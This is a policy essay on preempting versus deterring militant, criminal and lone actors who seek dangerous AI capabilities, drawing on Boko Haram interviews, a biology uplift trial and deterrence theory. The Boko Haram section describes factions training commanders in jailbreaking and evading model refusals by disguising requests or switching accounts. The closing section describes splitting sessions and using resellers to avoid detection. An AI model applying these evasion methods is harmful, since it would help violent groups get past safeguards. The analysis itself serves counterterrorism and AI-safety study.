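# Preemption versus deterrence against non-state groups seeking dangerous AI capabilities

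## The groups, the capabilities they seek and the possible responses

A government can deal with an adversary before it attacks through preemption, which takes away the adversary's means of attacking, or deterrence, which persuades the adversary not to use them. Much of the theory developed around conflicts between states, which have borders, armies and leaders that an opponent can threaten. The same choice arises with non-state actors such as armed movements, terrorist networks, criminal gangs and lone attackers. Some of these have state sponsors.

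Artificial intelligence bears on that choice because it changes who can get expert help. Anyone with a phone can put technical questions to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and some militants already ask about weapons and tactics. The worry is that such a group will gain a dangerous capability, meaning the ability to cause mass casualties or large-scale disruption, where AI supplies a part that the group lacked. A group that already builds truck bombs and uses a chatbot to translate its leaflets has gained no dangerous capability from AI. Researchers use the term uplift for how much more a person or group can do with AI than with the other means available, such as a search engine, a manual or an experienced comrade. Much of the evidence on terrorist use of AI lacks this comparison.

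### Acting on the group or on its choice

In a hypothetical case, six members of a militant cell want a weapon that none of them knows how to build. They open accounts with an AI company and ask its model for help with the design. The company notices some of the questions and tells the police.

The company can close the accounts, and the police can seize the cell's laptops or arrest its members. These are preventive actions, which are measures meant to remove an identified group's ability to do harm before it attacks, whatever the group intends or fears. Preventive action short of military force is called disruption. Preemption, in the strict sense, is preventive action against an attack believed to be imminent, as when the cell has finished the weapon and is loading it into a van, though many writers use the word for all preventive action. How near an attack must be to count as imminent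 is a legal question that matters most when a government is considering military force.

Under deterrence, the cell still decides whether to go ahead. In deterrence by punishment, the government threatens to punish members afterwards, for instance with long prison terms for anyone who designs a weapon with AI. In deterrence by denial, the government makes success look unlikely. For example, the cell might learn that suppliers check orders for the parts it needs, conclude that the plan will fail and drop it. Both approaches work only if the members hear of the threat or the obstacle, believe in it and care about it.

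A rough inequality shows where each measure bites. Suppose that the cell goes ahead if

p × B > q × C + K

where p is the chance of success as the members see it, B is the value they put on success, q is the chance they see of being punished, C is how bad the punishment would be for them, and K is the money and effort that the attempt costs. Threats of punishment raise q or C. Denial lowers p, and may raise K. Every term is a belief or a preference of the cell's members, and the formula assumes that they weigh such things at all, which is doubtful for some groups. Preventive action needs none of these terms to change. The members may want the weapon as much as ever, but they no longer have the laptops, or their liberty.

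The inequality uses the cell's estimate of its chance of success, not the real chance. Defence reduces the real chance and the damage if the attack succeeds. It covers measures that limit the harm of an attempt whether or not they discourage it, such as barriers around a likely target or hospitals ready for the casualties. A barrier that the cell does not know about still protects people, although it has no deterrent effect. A dummy camera may discourage an attack even though it offers no physical protection.

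Access control is a rule that applies to every user or buyer rather than to one group. The AI company might check the identity of every customer who wants help with advanced chemistry. Such a rule can stop a cell that nobody has noticed, but it also delays honest customers and reduces their privacy. Preventive action, by contrast, requires detection, which means finding out that someone is preparing harm. Both preventive action and punishment require attribution, which means establishing who is responsible with enough confidence to respond.

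A single measure can have several of these effects. When the company bans the six accounts, it immediately ends the cell's access to that model, whatever the members want. If they give up because they expect new accounts to be banned too, the ban has also deterred them by denial. Fear of arrest may also deter them if they suspect that the company has passed on their names. But they may equally well sign up with a competitor the next morning, in which case the ban's preventive effect lasted only one night. This is displacement, a blocked group's move to another tool, supplier, target or country. The company cannot easily tell these outcomes apart at first, because in each case the accounts are closed and the questions have stopped.

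### Which groups

Deterrence depends on what a group wants and what it can lose, while preventive action depends on whether anyone can find and reach it. Groups differ widely in all these respects.

An armed movement that holds territory has camps, workshops and usually a population that it hopes to rule. One example is Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, which has two rival factions. The Associated Press article *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones* (2026) relays findings by the Institute for Security Studies, a think tank, about the faction aligned with the Islamic State, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). ISWAP has reportedly gone from looting drones to making and arming them in its own workshops, without the backing of a foreign state. An enemy can threaten or bomb such workshops. They also let a movement turn technical advice into hardware,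 which is much harder for a lone attacker in a rented flat.

When a movement has a state sponsor, the sponsor's fears also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian consider Iran and expect its AI support for proxies to go mostly into propaganda, cyber disruption and targeted help. Sponsors generally want to avoid direct confrontation with stronger states, and they may not want a proxy to develop capabilities they did not foresee.

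Terrorist networks such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State spread people and know-how over many countries, so losing one camp does not erase what the other branches know. Political aims still restrain many of them. Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, points out in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that many groups calibrate their violence carefully, which he treats as a reason to worry about targeted attacks as well as catastrophic ones. Byman and Subrahmanian add that even the Islamic State would not want a biological attack to strike large numbers of its own supporters.

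Criminal gangs want money, and they can use AI to write convincing phishing messages, forge documents and invent identities. Byman and Subrahmanian rate sophisticated profit-seeking organisations above most terrorist groups in expertise and discipline. A gang might well disrupt a hospital or a pipeline while extorting money, but mass killing would bring in little revenue and provoke a manhunt.

Apocalyptic sects lack that kind of restraint, because they may want mass death or the end of the world. The standard example, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, sought biological weapons, had many scientists and engineers among its members and, according to CSIS, reached limited weaponisation.

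Lone attackers and very small cells have no territory and often no organisation to bargain with. Some also have no constituency. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation uses the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and want it to collapse. Such attackers usually lack training, and many fail for that reason, so they may gain the most from sustained technical advice from AI.

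Real groups can fit more than one of these types. ISWAP, for example, governs territory but is also part of the Islamic State's network, through which it gained much of its knowledge of AI.

### Four routes to a capability

The simplest route is to use a company's model through an ordinary account. The model runs on servers that the company or its cloud supplier controls, so the company can monitor what users ask, have the model refuse, close the account or call the police. Users try to get past refusals by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse.

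A group can instead download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on its own machine. Nobody can then withdraw the model, and no company sees the group's questions. Fishman concedes that these models are less powerful than the best commercial ones, but he expects violent groups to like them because they are free, some run on fairly simple devices, and users can fine-tune them (train them further on chosen material) for violent purposes. A drone that picks its targets badly may be good enough for someone who means to attack a crowd, even though it is of little use to most armies. Fishman discloses that his company, Cinder, sells safety services to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

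Byman and Subrahmanian think the gap in quality is smaller, with the newest shared models probably not far behind those of the large firms. They counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 26 May 2026. A supply that large would be hard to police, but the count does not measure how many of the models could help with a weapon, and many may be small or near-copies of one another.

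Stealing weights would give a group a model that its developer never released and could no longer monitor. The thieves would have to break into a well-guarded company or recruit someone inside it, then find enough compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models). This task suits skilled criminals or a state-backed group rather than the six-member cell.

The last possibility is to train a model from scratch. Fishman notes that advancing the most capable models takes expensive computing systems that states or large firms generally control. Byman and Subrahmanian likewise expect terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and openly available tools. For most groups, then, the practical choice is between using a company's model through an account and downloading an open one. Governments have very different options in each case, because a company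 can close an account but nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

### What Boko Haram did with AI

Until 2026, most public evidence on terrorist use of AI came from what groups posted online, so it was largely propaganda. For her July 2026 study, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and told reporters that people opened up only after a long effort to build trust.

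The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and described asking AI for help at every stage of an operation. They said they used it to identify captured military hardware, fix weapons and refine explosive devices before attacks, and to work out what had gone wrong afterwards. One former fighter recalled an assault by 200 men in which 60 died, and said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

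Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives brought laptops to ISWAP's camps and trained selected commanders in prompting and jailbreaking. One session drew about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions then set up AI units of between five and 20 people each, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to the unit, whose members queried several models and returned the answers. Contacts outside Nigeria helped with accounts and paid subscriptions. A faction organised this way can keep using the tools after losing a trained member or an account.

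When a model refused, the units disguised the request as something legitimate, asked their trainers for help or switched to another account or product. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) relays the companies' responses from the New York Times. OpenAI said such use violates its policies, while Google and Anthropic pointed to protections designed to refuse dangerous requests. ASIS notes that the use in the study dates mainly from 2024 and that the companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since. Juelich did not test whether the units' methods still work.

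The interviews cannot establish how much AI added. The witnesses were former members recalling events from a year or more earlier, and they may have overrated a tool that impressed them or embellished their accounts. Nobody compared units that had AI with units that did not. HSToday reports that Juelich does not measure the gain in capability or claim that AI enabled attacks the group could not otherwise have carried out. However, in a passage that ASIS quotes from her study, she writes that several AI-assisted improvements together made coordinated drone attacks on multiple sites possible. Recollections alone are weak evidence for such a strong causal claim.

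After a defensive trench stopped an assault on a military base, ISWAP asked AI how to jump such trenches on motorcycles, an idea its members had taken from a film. The mechanics altered the machines and the fighters practised. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A former commander told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy instead, but in this case the group used AI and still lost fighters to trial and error. It did get fighters over the trench, though mechanics working from the film alone might have achieved the same result.

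The interviews are better evidence of intent and organisation. They show that Boko Haram adopted the technology within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, put people and money into it and treated refusals as a nuisance. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Its use of AI remained conventional, however, so on this evidence it has gained deadlier bombs and better tactics from AI but not a dangerous capability in the sense defined above.

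Other cases support the same conclusion. Byman and Subrahmanian cite a charge sheet in which Indian investigators allege that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket-borne explosive. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found a marked rise during 2025 in documented plots involving commercial AI tools. Some of that rise may just reflect growing chatbot use across the whole population. In the text that Homeland Security News Wire republished, Juelich herself mentions rocket-guidance software that the Houthis in Yemen wrote with Anthropic's coding tool, and a covert test in which US government auditors got viable attack plans from four chatbots.

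### The case for a restrained forecast

Byman and Subrahmanian think the effect of AI on terrorism will be "more restrained than pessimists fear". They argue that terrorist groups favour methods they know to work, because failure wastes scarce money and can expose a network or kill its members. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Experiments also attract surveillance, and few members are scientists. Many attacks fail because the group lacks trust, discipline or steady nerves, which a chatbot does not provide. Groups do adopt technology once it is cheap and widespread, as the Islamic State did with social media. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent and to have larger effects on propaganda, recruitment and fraud.

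The Boko Haram interviews contradict part of this picture. Fishman remembers wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda had not taken to social media, which it did in earnest about three years later. Boko Haram's factions adopted AI within months and used it for purposes well beyond propaganda. There is less disagreement about the size of the effect. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said that Juelich's interviews supported his own research, which pointed to a "force multiplier" rather than to new kinds of attack or weapon. Byman and Subrahmanian also grant that small improvements matter where a capable group already attacks often.

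The main question is whether groups will stay as cautious as they have been. If they avoid new methods because experiments are expensive and dangerous, a tool that makes experiments cheaper and safer weakens that reason. The 80 percent figure describes a decade in which most attackers had no such tool. But advice removes only some of the obstacles. A group still has to buy materials, test devices and avoid informers, and the motorcycle deaths suggest that practice remains dangerous even with good instructions, if the instructions were good. The restrained forecast looks sound for conventional attacks in the near term. It is a weaker guide to sects and nihilistic individuals, whom Byman and Subrahmanian identify as the bigger danger for biological weapons.

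### What a laboratory trial found about biology

With a contagious pathogen, even a modest gain in competence could cause many deaths. In biology, however, text can teach a beginner only so much, because much laboratory skill is tacit and learned through hands-on practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

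Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 people could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use the internet without AI. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The end product was a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells and that is not known to cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so such filtering does not explain the results.

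The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent), but that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

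So few people finished that the headline result is weak evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they put the chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success at roughly 36 percent. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, after the fact, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both AI being a hindrance and AI more than doubling the success rate. The trial is thus good evidence against a huge effect on untrained people in 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

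The result is harder to apply to a real group. The laboratory was already stocked, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project, so an actual plot would face obstacles that the participants did not. But the participants worked alone after four hours of training in the use of AI, whereas Boko Haram's units had coaches and years of practice. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. They also suggest that trained biologists get more out of a model than novices do, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask the right follow-up question. If so, a sect with Aum Shinrikyo's scientists could gain more than the trial indicates.

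## Testing whether a group can be deterred

A threat of punishment may deter a group from seeking a dangerous AI capability it could obtain, but only if the group hears and believes the threat, values what it stands to lose more than what it expects to gain, and expects the government not to punish it if it refrains. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, set out roughly these conditions for states dealing with terrorist groups. They add that a group need not be fully rational, as long as potential losses and gains carry enough weight in its decisions.

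Deterrence requires sparing a group that complies. If the members of a cell expect arrest whatever they do, threatening to arrest them for seeking a weapon gives them no reason to stop. Deterrence is therefore in tension with preventive action, because a government that has vowed to wipe a group out can hardly promise to leave it alone. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, lists the poor fit between deterrence and eradication among the obstacles to deterring terrorists.

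### A ransomware gang in numbers

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, lock its files and demand payment. Suppose that one such gang is considering an AI-assisted attack on a hospital and already has everything it needs, so that K, the cost of the attempt in the earlier inequality, is close to zero. The gang then attacks if

p × B > q × C

where p and B are again the chance and value of success, and q and C the chance and cost of punishment. All the figures here are invented. The gang sees an even chance of a $2 million ransom, which is worth 0.5 × $2m = $1m to it. It also sees a 2 percent chance of a punishment that its members would pay $20 million to avoid, an expected cost of 0.02 × $20m = $0.4m. The gang attacks. If better police work raises the chance of punishment to 6 percent, the expected cost becomes 0.06 × $20m = $1.2m, and the gang stops.

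The break-even point is a 5 percent chance of punishment. Raising that chance from 2 to 4 percent would double the gang's risk without preventing this attack, though it might discourage a gang with less to gain. In this calculation, tripling the punishment has the same effect as tripling the chance of it, but a 60-year sentence is hardly three times as frightening as a 20-year one to someone who never expects to be tried.

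Better AI can make a previously effective threat fail. If a better model raises the gang's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected gain rises to $1.4m and the 6 percent risk no longer deters it. AI may also lower q. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which would encourage attackers who expect to stay anonymous.

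The arithmetic also shows why it matters whether the gang expects mercy. Suppose its members already see a 5 percent chance of prison for past crimes. The hospital attack raises that to 6 percent, so it adds only 0.01 × $20m = $0.2m to their expected punishment, and they go ahead. If r is the chance of punishment when the gang refrains, the condition becomes

p × B > (q − r) × C

By this reasoning, hackers with several indictments behind them may be harder to deter than beginners.

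A government can also threaten to punish earlier steps in a plot. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that planning the attacks of 11 September 2001 took about five years and included recruitment, visas, money and flight lessons. Success is far from certain at the start of such a project, so a smaller risk of punishment can outweigh the expected gain. If the gang's hospital attack is still a vague plan with a 10 percent chance of succeeding, it is worth only $0.2m to the gang, and the original 2 percent risk is enough to discourage it. Even someone willing to die in an attack that was certain to succeed might not start one that will probably fail. But early steps are the hardest to detect. For example, a bomb-maker's chemistry question to a chatbot can look much the same as a student's.

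### Groups that welcome death

If the members of a group do not mind dying, the threat of death adds nothing to C, and raising q makes no difference. If they regard death at the hands of the police as martyrdom, C is negative and the threat attracts them. Unless the government can threaten something other than the members' own lives and liberty, it can rely only on denial, by lowering p or raising K.

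Deterrence by denial has some effect even on suicide attackers. Davis and Jenkins conclude from past cases that hardened terrorists dislike the risk that an operation will fail. A foot soldier may accept death in a spectacular attack but see little appeal in dying on a failed mission. Leaders care about control and about whether their side seems to be winning, so they tend to be cautious about the mission even when they care little about the people they send on it.

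However, once punishment drops out of the inequality and the attempt requires little, a small chance of success may be enough to justify it. The group will then give up a plan mainly because it has a better use for its people and money, often another target. Trager and Zagorcheva discuss the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The attackers chose Africa partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. Trager and Zagorcheva count this as a partial success for denial, since the attackers would have preferred a more valuable target, but the bombings still killed more than 200 people. Hardening also doesn't always divert attackers. In 2006 British police broke up a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, although aircraft were by then among the best-guarded civilian targets in the world.

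If a group seeking weapons of mass destruction switches to conventional weapons instead, that displacement may be a good result. A sect that gives up on a pathogen and turns to a truck bomb still intends to kill, but it will probably kill far fewer people.

### The case for limiting capabilities instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect great powers to restrain one another, partly by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Such threats work by influencing a rival's intent. They do not think such threats can robustly deter "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), because these actors are less predictable.

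They therefore want governments to limit what these groups can do, much as existing controls keep uranium and nerve-agent ingredients from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling. Developers would protect model weights from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use. Their pessimism about defence strengthens the case for these limits. They argue that a new pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and that power and water systems often run old software with known vulnerabilities. If they are right, attackers have good reason to expect success, so better defences will be a weak deterrent too.

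A group that is hard to predict can still be deterred. But the argument for preemption doesn't have to assume that terrorists are irrational, because it can rest on the scale of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups would like a weapon able to kill 100,000 people and that threats dissuade 95 of them. That would be an excellent result against kidnapping, but here it leaves five groups still trying, and one success would be a catastrophe. A great power, by contrast, has only a few peers to deter and can study each of them for decades.

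The plan still relies on deterrence, but it threatens suppliers instead of end users. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fines, criminal charges and bans on future shipments when chips are found with unauthorised users. These penalties deter traders, who have businesses to lose, to keep chips from people who may have nothing to lose.

### What else a threat can reach

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterrence can work against terrorists. They accept that some militants do not fear death, but argue that a state can threaten other things, including the group's cause. They were responding to a view that many American officials and scholars held after the 2001 attacks, and that President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy also stated, that deterrence was useless against terrorists.

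Trager and Zagorcheva measure a group's motivation by how much more it values its political goals than life, liberty and property. Ordinary punishment can deter a weakly motivated group. To deter a strongly motivated one, a government has to put the political goals themselves at risk, and it has something to offer only if it can accept part of what the group wants. Trager and Zagorcheva agree that deterrence fails when the group is strongly motivated and the two sides want exactly opposite things. For the United States, they placed only parts of the al-Qaeda network in that category, since most groups on the US terrorism list cared mainly about a local conflict.

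The difficulty of finding terrorists matters less for threats of this kind, because a government can set back a group's cause without locating any members, for instance by sending aid to the government the group is fighting or by restricting the group's fundraising. Trager and Zagorcheva think that threats of force are most useful when force would hurt the group but could not destroy it. A state would have little reason to bargain with a group it could easily destroy, and its threats would be empty if force could not hurt the group.

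Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. According to intelligence sources, it had opened its largest camp to foreign jihadists at Osama bin Laden's request. Government forces overran that camp in 2000, but the MILF went on fighting. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments tried a narrower approach, threatening to have the group listed as a foreign terrorist organisation. The United States later warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian ally of al-Qaeda. Meanwhile, peace talks offered the prospect of some autonomy.

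In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiyah. It later gave the army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf, a kidnapping group in the same region. The MILF had worked with al-Qaeda before, so it was plainly willing to. That gives the case an advantage over most claimed successes of deterrence, where the group may never have wanted to do the thing in question. But a promise to help with arrests is weaker evidence than arrests would be, and the MILF had its own reasons to want Abu Sayyaf gone. The demand was also modest, since the MILF only had to drop allies who mattered less to it than its cause.

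Another of their examples looks weaker now. In 1996, after an Israeli bombardment of Lebanon, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the bargain had generally held, but within months of their article's publication, a Hezbollah raid across the border set off the 2006 war. The agreement had usefully limited the violence for years, but a government that treated it as permanent would have been unprepared for the war.

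They also warn that a lull in attacks can be deceptive, because a group that expects retaliation for small attacks may wait and build up the means for a large one. This matters for AI because a movement that stopped attacking while its members worked on a new weapon would look, from outside, like one that had been deterred.

Davis and Jenkins call the concept of deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism and prefer to speak of influence, but much of their practical advice is consistent with deterrence. They treat al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logistics people, recruiters, foot soldiers and preachers. A rich financier living comfortably has far more to lose than a fighter in a cave, as does a state that shelters the network.

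For weapons of mass destruction they go much further, proposing that the United States threaten any state or organisation that even tolerates terrorists acquiring such weapons on its territory. The United States would announce in advance that it would accept weaker evidence of guilt and might remove regimes by force. This threat might well make governments police their own territory. But accepting weaker evidence raises r for the innocent as well as q for the guilty. The weaker the evidence required, the less a government gains by behaving well, because it may be punished for something it did not know about.

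Another suggestion, specific to biological weapons, is to spread awareness that a contagious disease released in America would soon reach the Middle East and kill many people there. This might make a group hesitate if it has a population of its own to protect, but it would not deter a sect that wants everyone to die.

### Which threats fit which groups

Armed movements that hold territory have the most to lose, including workshops, tax revenue and hopes of governing. But the state is often already attacking all of these. Nigeria has fought Boko Haram's factions for well over a decade, so a threat to bomb them if they use AI to design weapons adds little to what they already expect. The contacts abroad who helped the factions with chatbot subscriptions are a better target for threats. A contact who lives in a city with working courts may have a job, a bank account and a passport to lose.

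If a movement has a state sponsor, a government can threaten the sponsor. In 1998 Turkey massed troops on the Syrian border and demanded that Syria stop sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the militant Kurdistan Workers' Party. Syria expelled him, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya a few months later. Trager and Zagorcheva expect threats against sponsors to work best for the largest attacks, since the victim's response is likely to grow with the damage. A sponsor may get away with supplying rockets but would have to fear for its survival if it supplied a pathogen. Threatening sponsors helps less with AI tools that a group can buy or download on its own.

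International networks depend on exchanges between branches and allied groups, and a threat can make those exchanges riskier. Trager and Zagorcheva mention three members of the Irish Republican Army whom Colombia arrested in 2001 on suspicion of teaching bombing methods to Marxist guerrillas. Groups can also teach each other how to get around an AI model's refusals. A branch that cares mostly about its own region might keep such skills to itself if sharing them would bring a distant power into its war. The network's core has no such reason to hold back, because that power cannot accommodate its aims at all.

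Criminal gangs come closest to the calculating actor in the formula. Their members want money and the freedom to spend it, so prison, frozen funds and travel bans matter to them. Because they can choose among thousands of victims, a government can also try to steer them away from hospitals and pipelines, which would be a smaller change for them than giving up crime. Deterring them in either way depends on whether they live where the police can reach them.

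Apocalyptic sects give a government little to bargain over. But before its leaders commit to mass killing, a sect may still have property, ordinary members with doubts, and suppliers who want to stay in business, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Threats at that stage could influence the people around the leaders. Once the leaders have committed to mass killing, punishment is the wrong thing for a government to rely on.

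Lone attackers are difficult to deter from the start because nobody knows whom to threaten. The only threat that reaches them is the general law, and those who expect to die in the attack have little reason to fear it. Safeguards that deny them dangerous capabilities work better if they are visible. Someone who believes that an AI company reads suspicious requests and that a laboratory supplier checks its customers may choose a simpler weapon, such as a knife. Unlike the attacker, the company and the supplier are easy to find and have strong reasons to avoid a lawsuit, so the threat of liability can encourage them to make these checks.

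### The record against the Houthis and ransomware gangs

Two recent campaigns tested threats against groups that governments had strong reasons to stop. Neither concerned a weapon built with AI.

The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. In early January 2024 the United States and a group of allies warned them of consequences if they continued. The Houthis kept attacking, and on 12 January American and British forces began striking their missile sites and radars. The attacks on shipping went on through 2024 and sank two vessels. The Houthis had plainly heard the threat, and after the first strikes they had no reason to doubt it. But they had survived years of Saudi-led bombing, and defying the United States may have raised their standing at home.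 In the formula's terms, C was lower and B was higher than Washington assumed.

The Houthis paused their attacks when a ceasefire took hold in Gaza in January 2025, which suggests that their political aim mattered more than the bombing. In March the United States began a much heavier bombing campaign. In May Oman brokered an agreement under which the Americans stopped bombing and the Houthis stopped attacking American ships. The Houthis kept firing missiles at Israel, and in July they sank two more cargo ships. The agreement looks like the partial bargain that Trager and Zagorcheva describe, with a narrow demand and a clear offer. But the campaign was expensive for the United States too, and the Houthis could reasonably claim to have deterred Washington.

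Governments have mostly responded to ransomware gangs with indictments, sanctions and rewards for information. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so an American indictment mainly keeps members of a gang based there from travelling to countries that might hand them over. In December 2019 the United States charged the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, and imposed sanctions that barred American victims from paying it. The group carried on under new brand names, which hid its identity from the victims paying it. The sanctions evidently caused it enough trouble to make it disguise itself, but they did so by making ransoms harder to collect, which is closer to denial than to punishment.

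Fear has had some effect on whom ransomware gangs attack. In May 2021 an attack by the gang DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast. Facing a furious US government, the gang said it only wanted money and would vet its partners' targets in future. Days later it said it was closing. A likely successor, BlackMatter, advertised that it would spare hospitals and critical infrastructure, but then attacked American food and farming businesses. The gangs' promises show that they understood which attacks would provoke a government, but are weak evidence that they meant to avoid such attacks.

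Punishment can also remove a reason for restraint. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the servers of ALPHV, another ransomware operation. ALPHV's administrator responded by telling the hackers who used its software that they could now attack hospitals. In February 2024 one of them attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments for much of the American health system. The hackers might have attacked such a lucrative target anyway. But after the FBI's action, sparing hospitals no longer protected ALPHV, which corresponds to a higher r in the formula.

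Governments cannot count the attacks that gangs or militants considered and dropped, so a list of visible cases understates how well threats work. Even so, the cases suggest that threats have more often limited what determined groups do than stopped them entirely. Threats can usefully steer a gang away from pipelines when it can make money elsewhere, but a group that wants a weapon in order to kill many people has no equally good substitute.

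### National AI deterrence strategies

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, and its summary ranking puts adopting a formal US deterrence strategy for AI first for importance. The specialists worry that foreign governments will steal American model weights, sabotage AI infrastructure or coerce the people who work on it. A foreign government may doubt that Washington would respond at all, because private companies own the leading systems.

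Under the strategy, a largely classified policy would set out how American agencies should respond to different hostile acts. A short public statement would warn adversaries of consequences, such as economic sanctions, without specifying each one. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to decide how it will act when it is confident who was responsible but cannot prove it publicly.

This plan is about protecting AI from states, which is a different problem from protecting the public against a group that uses AI. The two overlap when a government steals model weights and passes them to a militant proxy, or when a criminal gang steals them for sale. The threat of sanctions could deter the government in the first case and perhaps the gang in the second, but it would not deter a cell that downloads a free model and runs it on a second-hand computer.

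## Detecting preparation and attributing attacks

Preventive action depends on detecting a plot before the attack, and punishment depends on attributing the attack afterwards. Attribution is often easier because investigators have a crime scene, a date to work back from and generous funding from an angry public. Before an attack, they have only hints, such as an odd purchase or a worrying question to a chatbot, and most of these come from people who will never attack anyone.

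Detecting preparation and attributing attacks both require telling the guilty from the innocent. Acting against the wrong group before an attack harms people who planned nothing. Blaming the wrong group after an attack also leaves the attackers free and raises r, the chance of punishment for those who refrain.

### What each route leaves behind

A group that uses a company's model through an ordinary account leaves the most evidence. The company can store the group's questions, payment details and internet addresses, and can link accounts that share them. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russia-based team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the team, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so anyone who looked at those eight alone would have found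 nothing wrong.

Users can make this trail harder to follow. Some split a project across many sessions so that no single one reveals its purpose, as a weapons cell in Yemen did. Others go through resellers, who pass on requests from many customers, so the AI company sees the reseller's account instead of the person asking. One reseller account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Some business services have "zero data retention", meaning the AI company does not keep the content. Even complete records can look harmless. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for supplier lists, price requests and tender documents, and Anthropic concedes that each request seemed mundane by itself.

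An open-weight model that a group runs on its own computer leaves much less evidence. The site that hosts it may log the download, but not what the user wants it for. When Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it analysed the attack with an open-weight model on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data left its systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The same arrangement would hide a plotter's work. Anthropic learned that one Chinese military researcher was running a private model on an internal network only because the researcher was also using Claude.

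A group without suitable hardware may rent it, as the Russian drone team did. The cloud provider can then see who pays and how much computing power they use, but usually not what they are doing with it. If the group owns its hardware, an intelligence service has to look for the people, messages, money, materials and tests around the model. For example, any of the foreign trainers and contacts that Boko Haram's AI units relied on could have become an informer.

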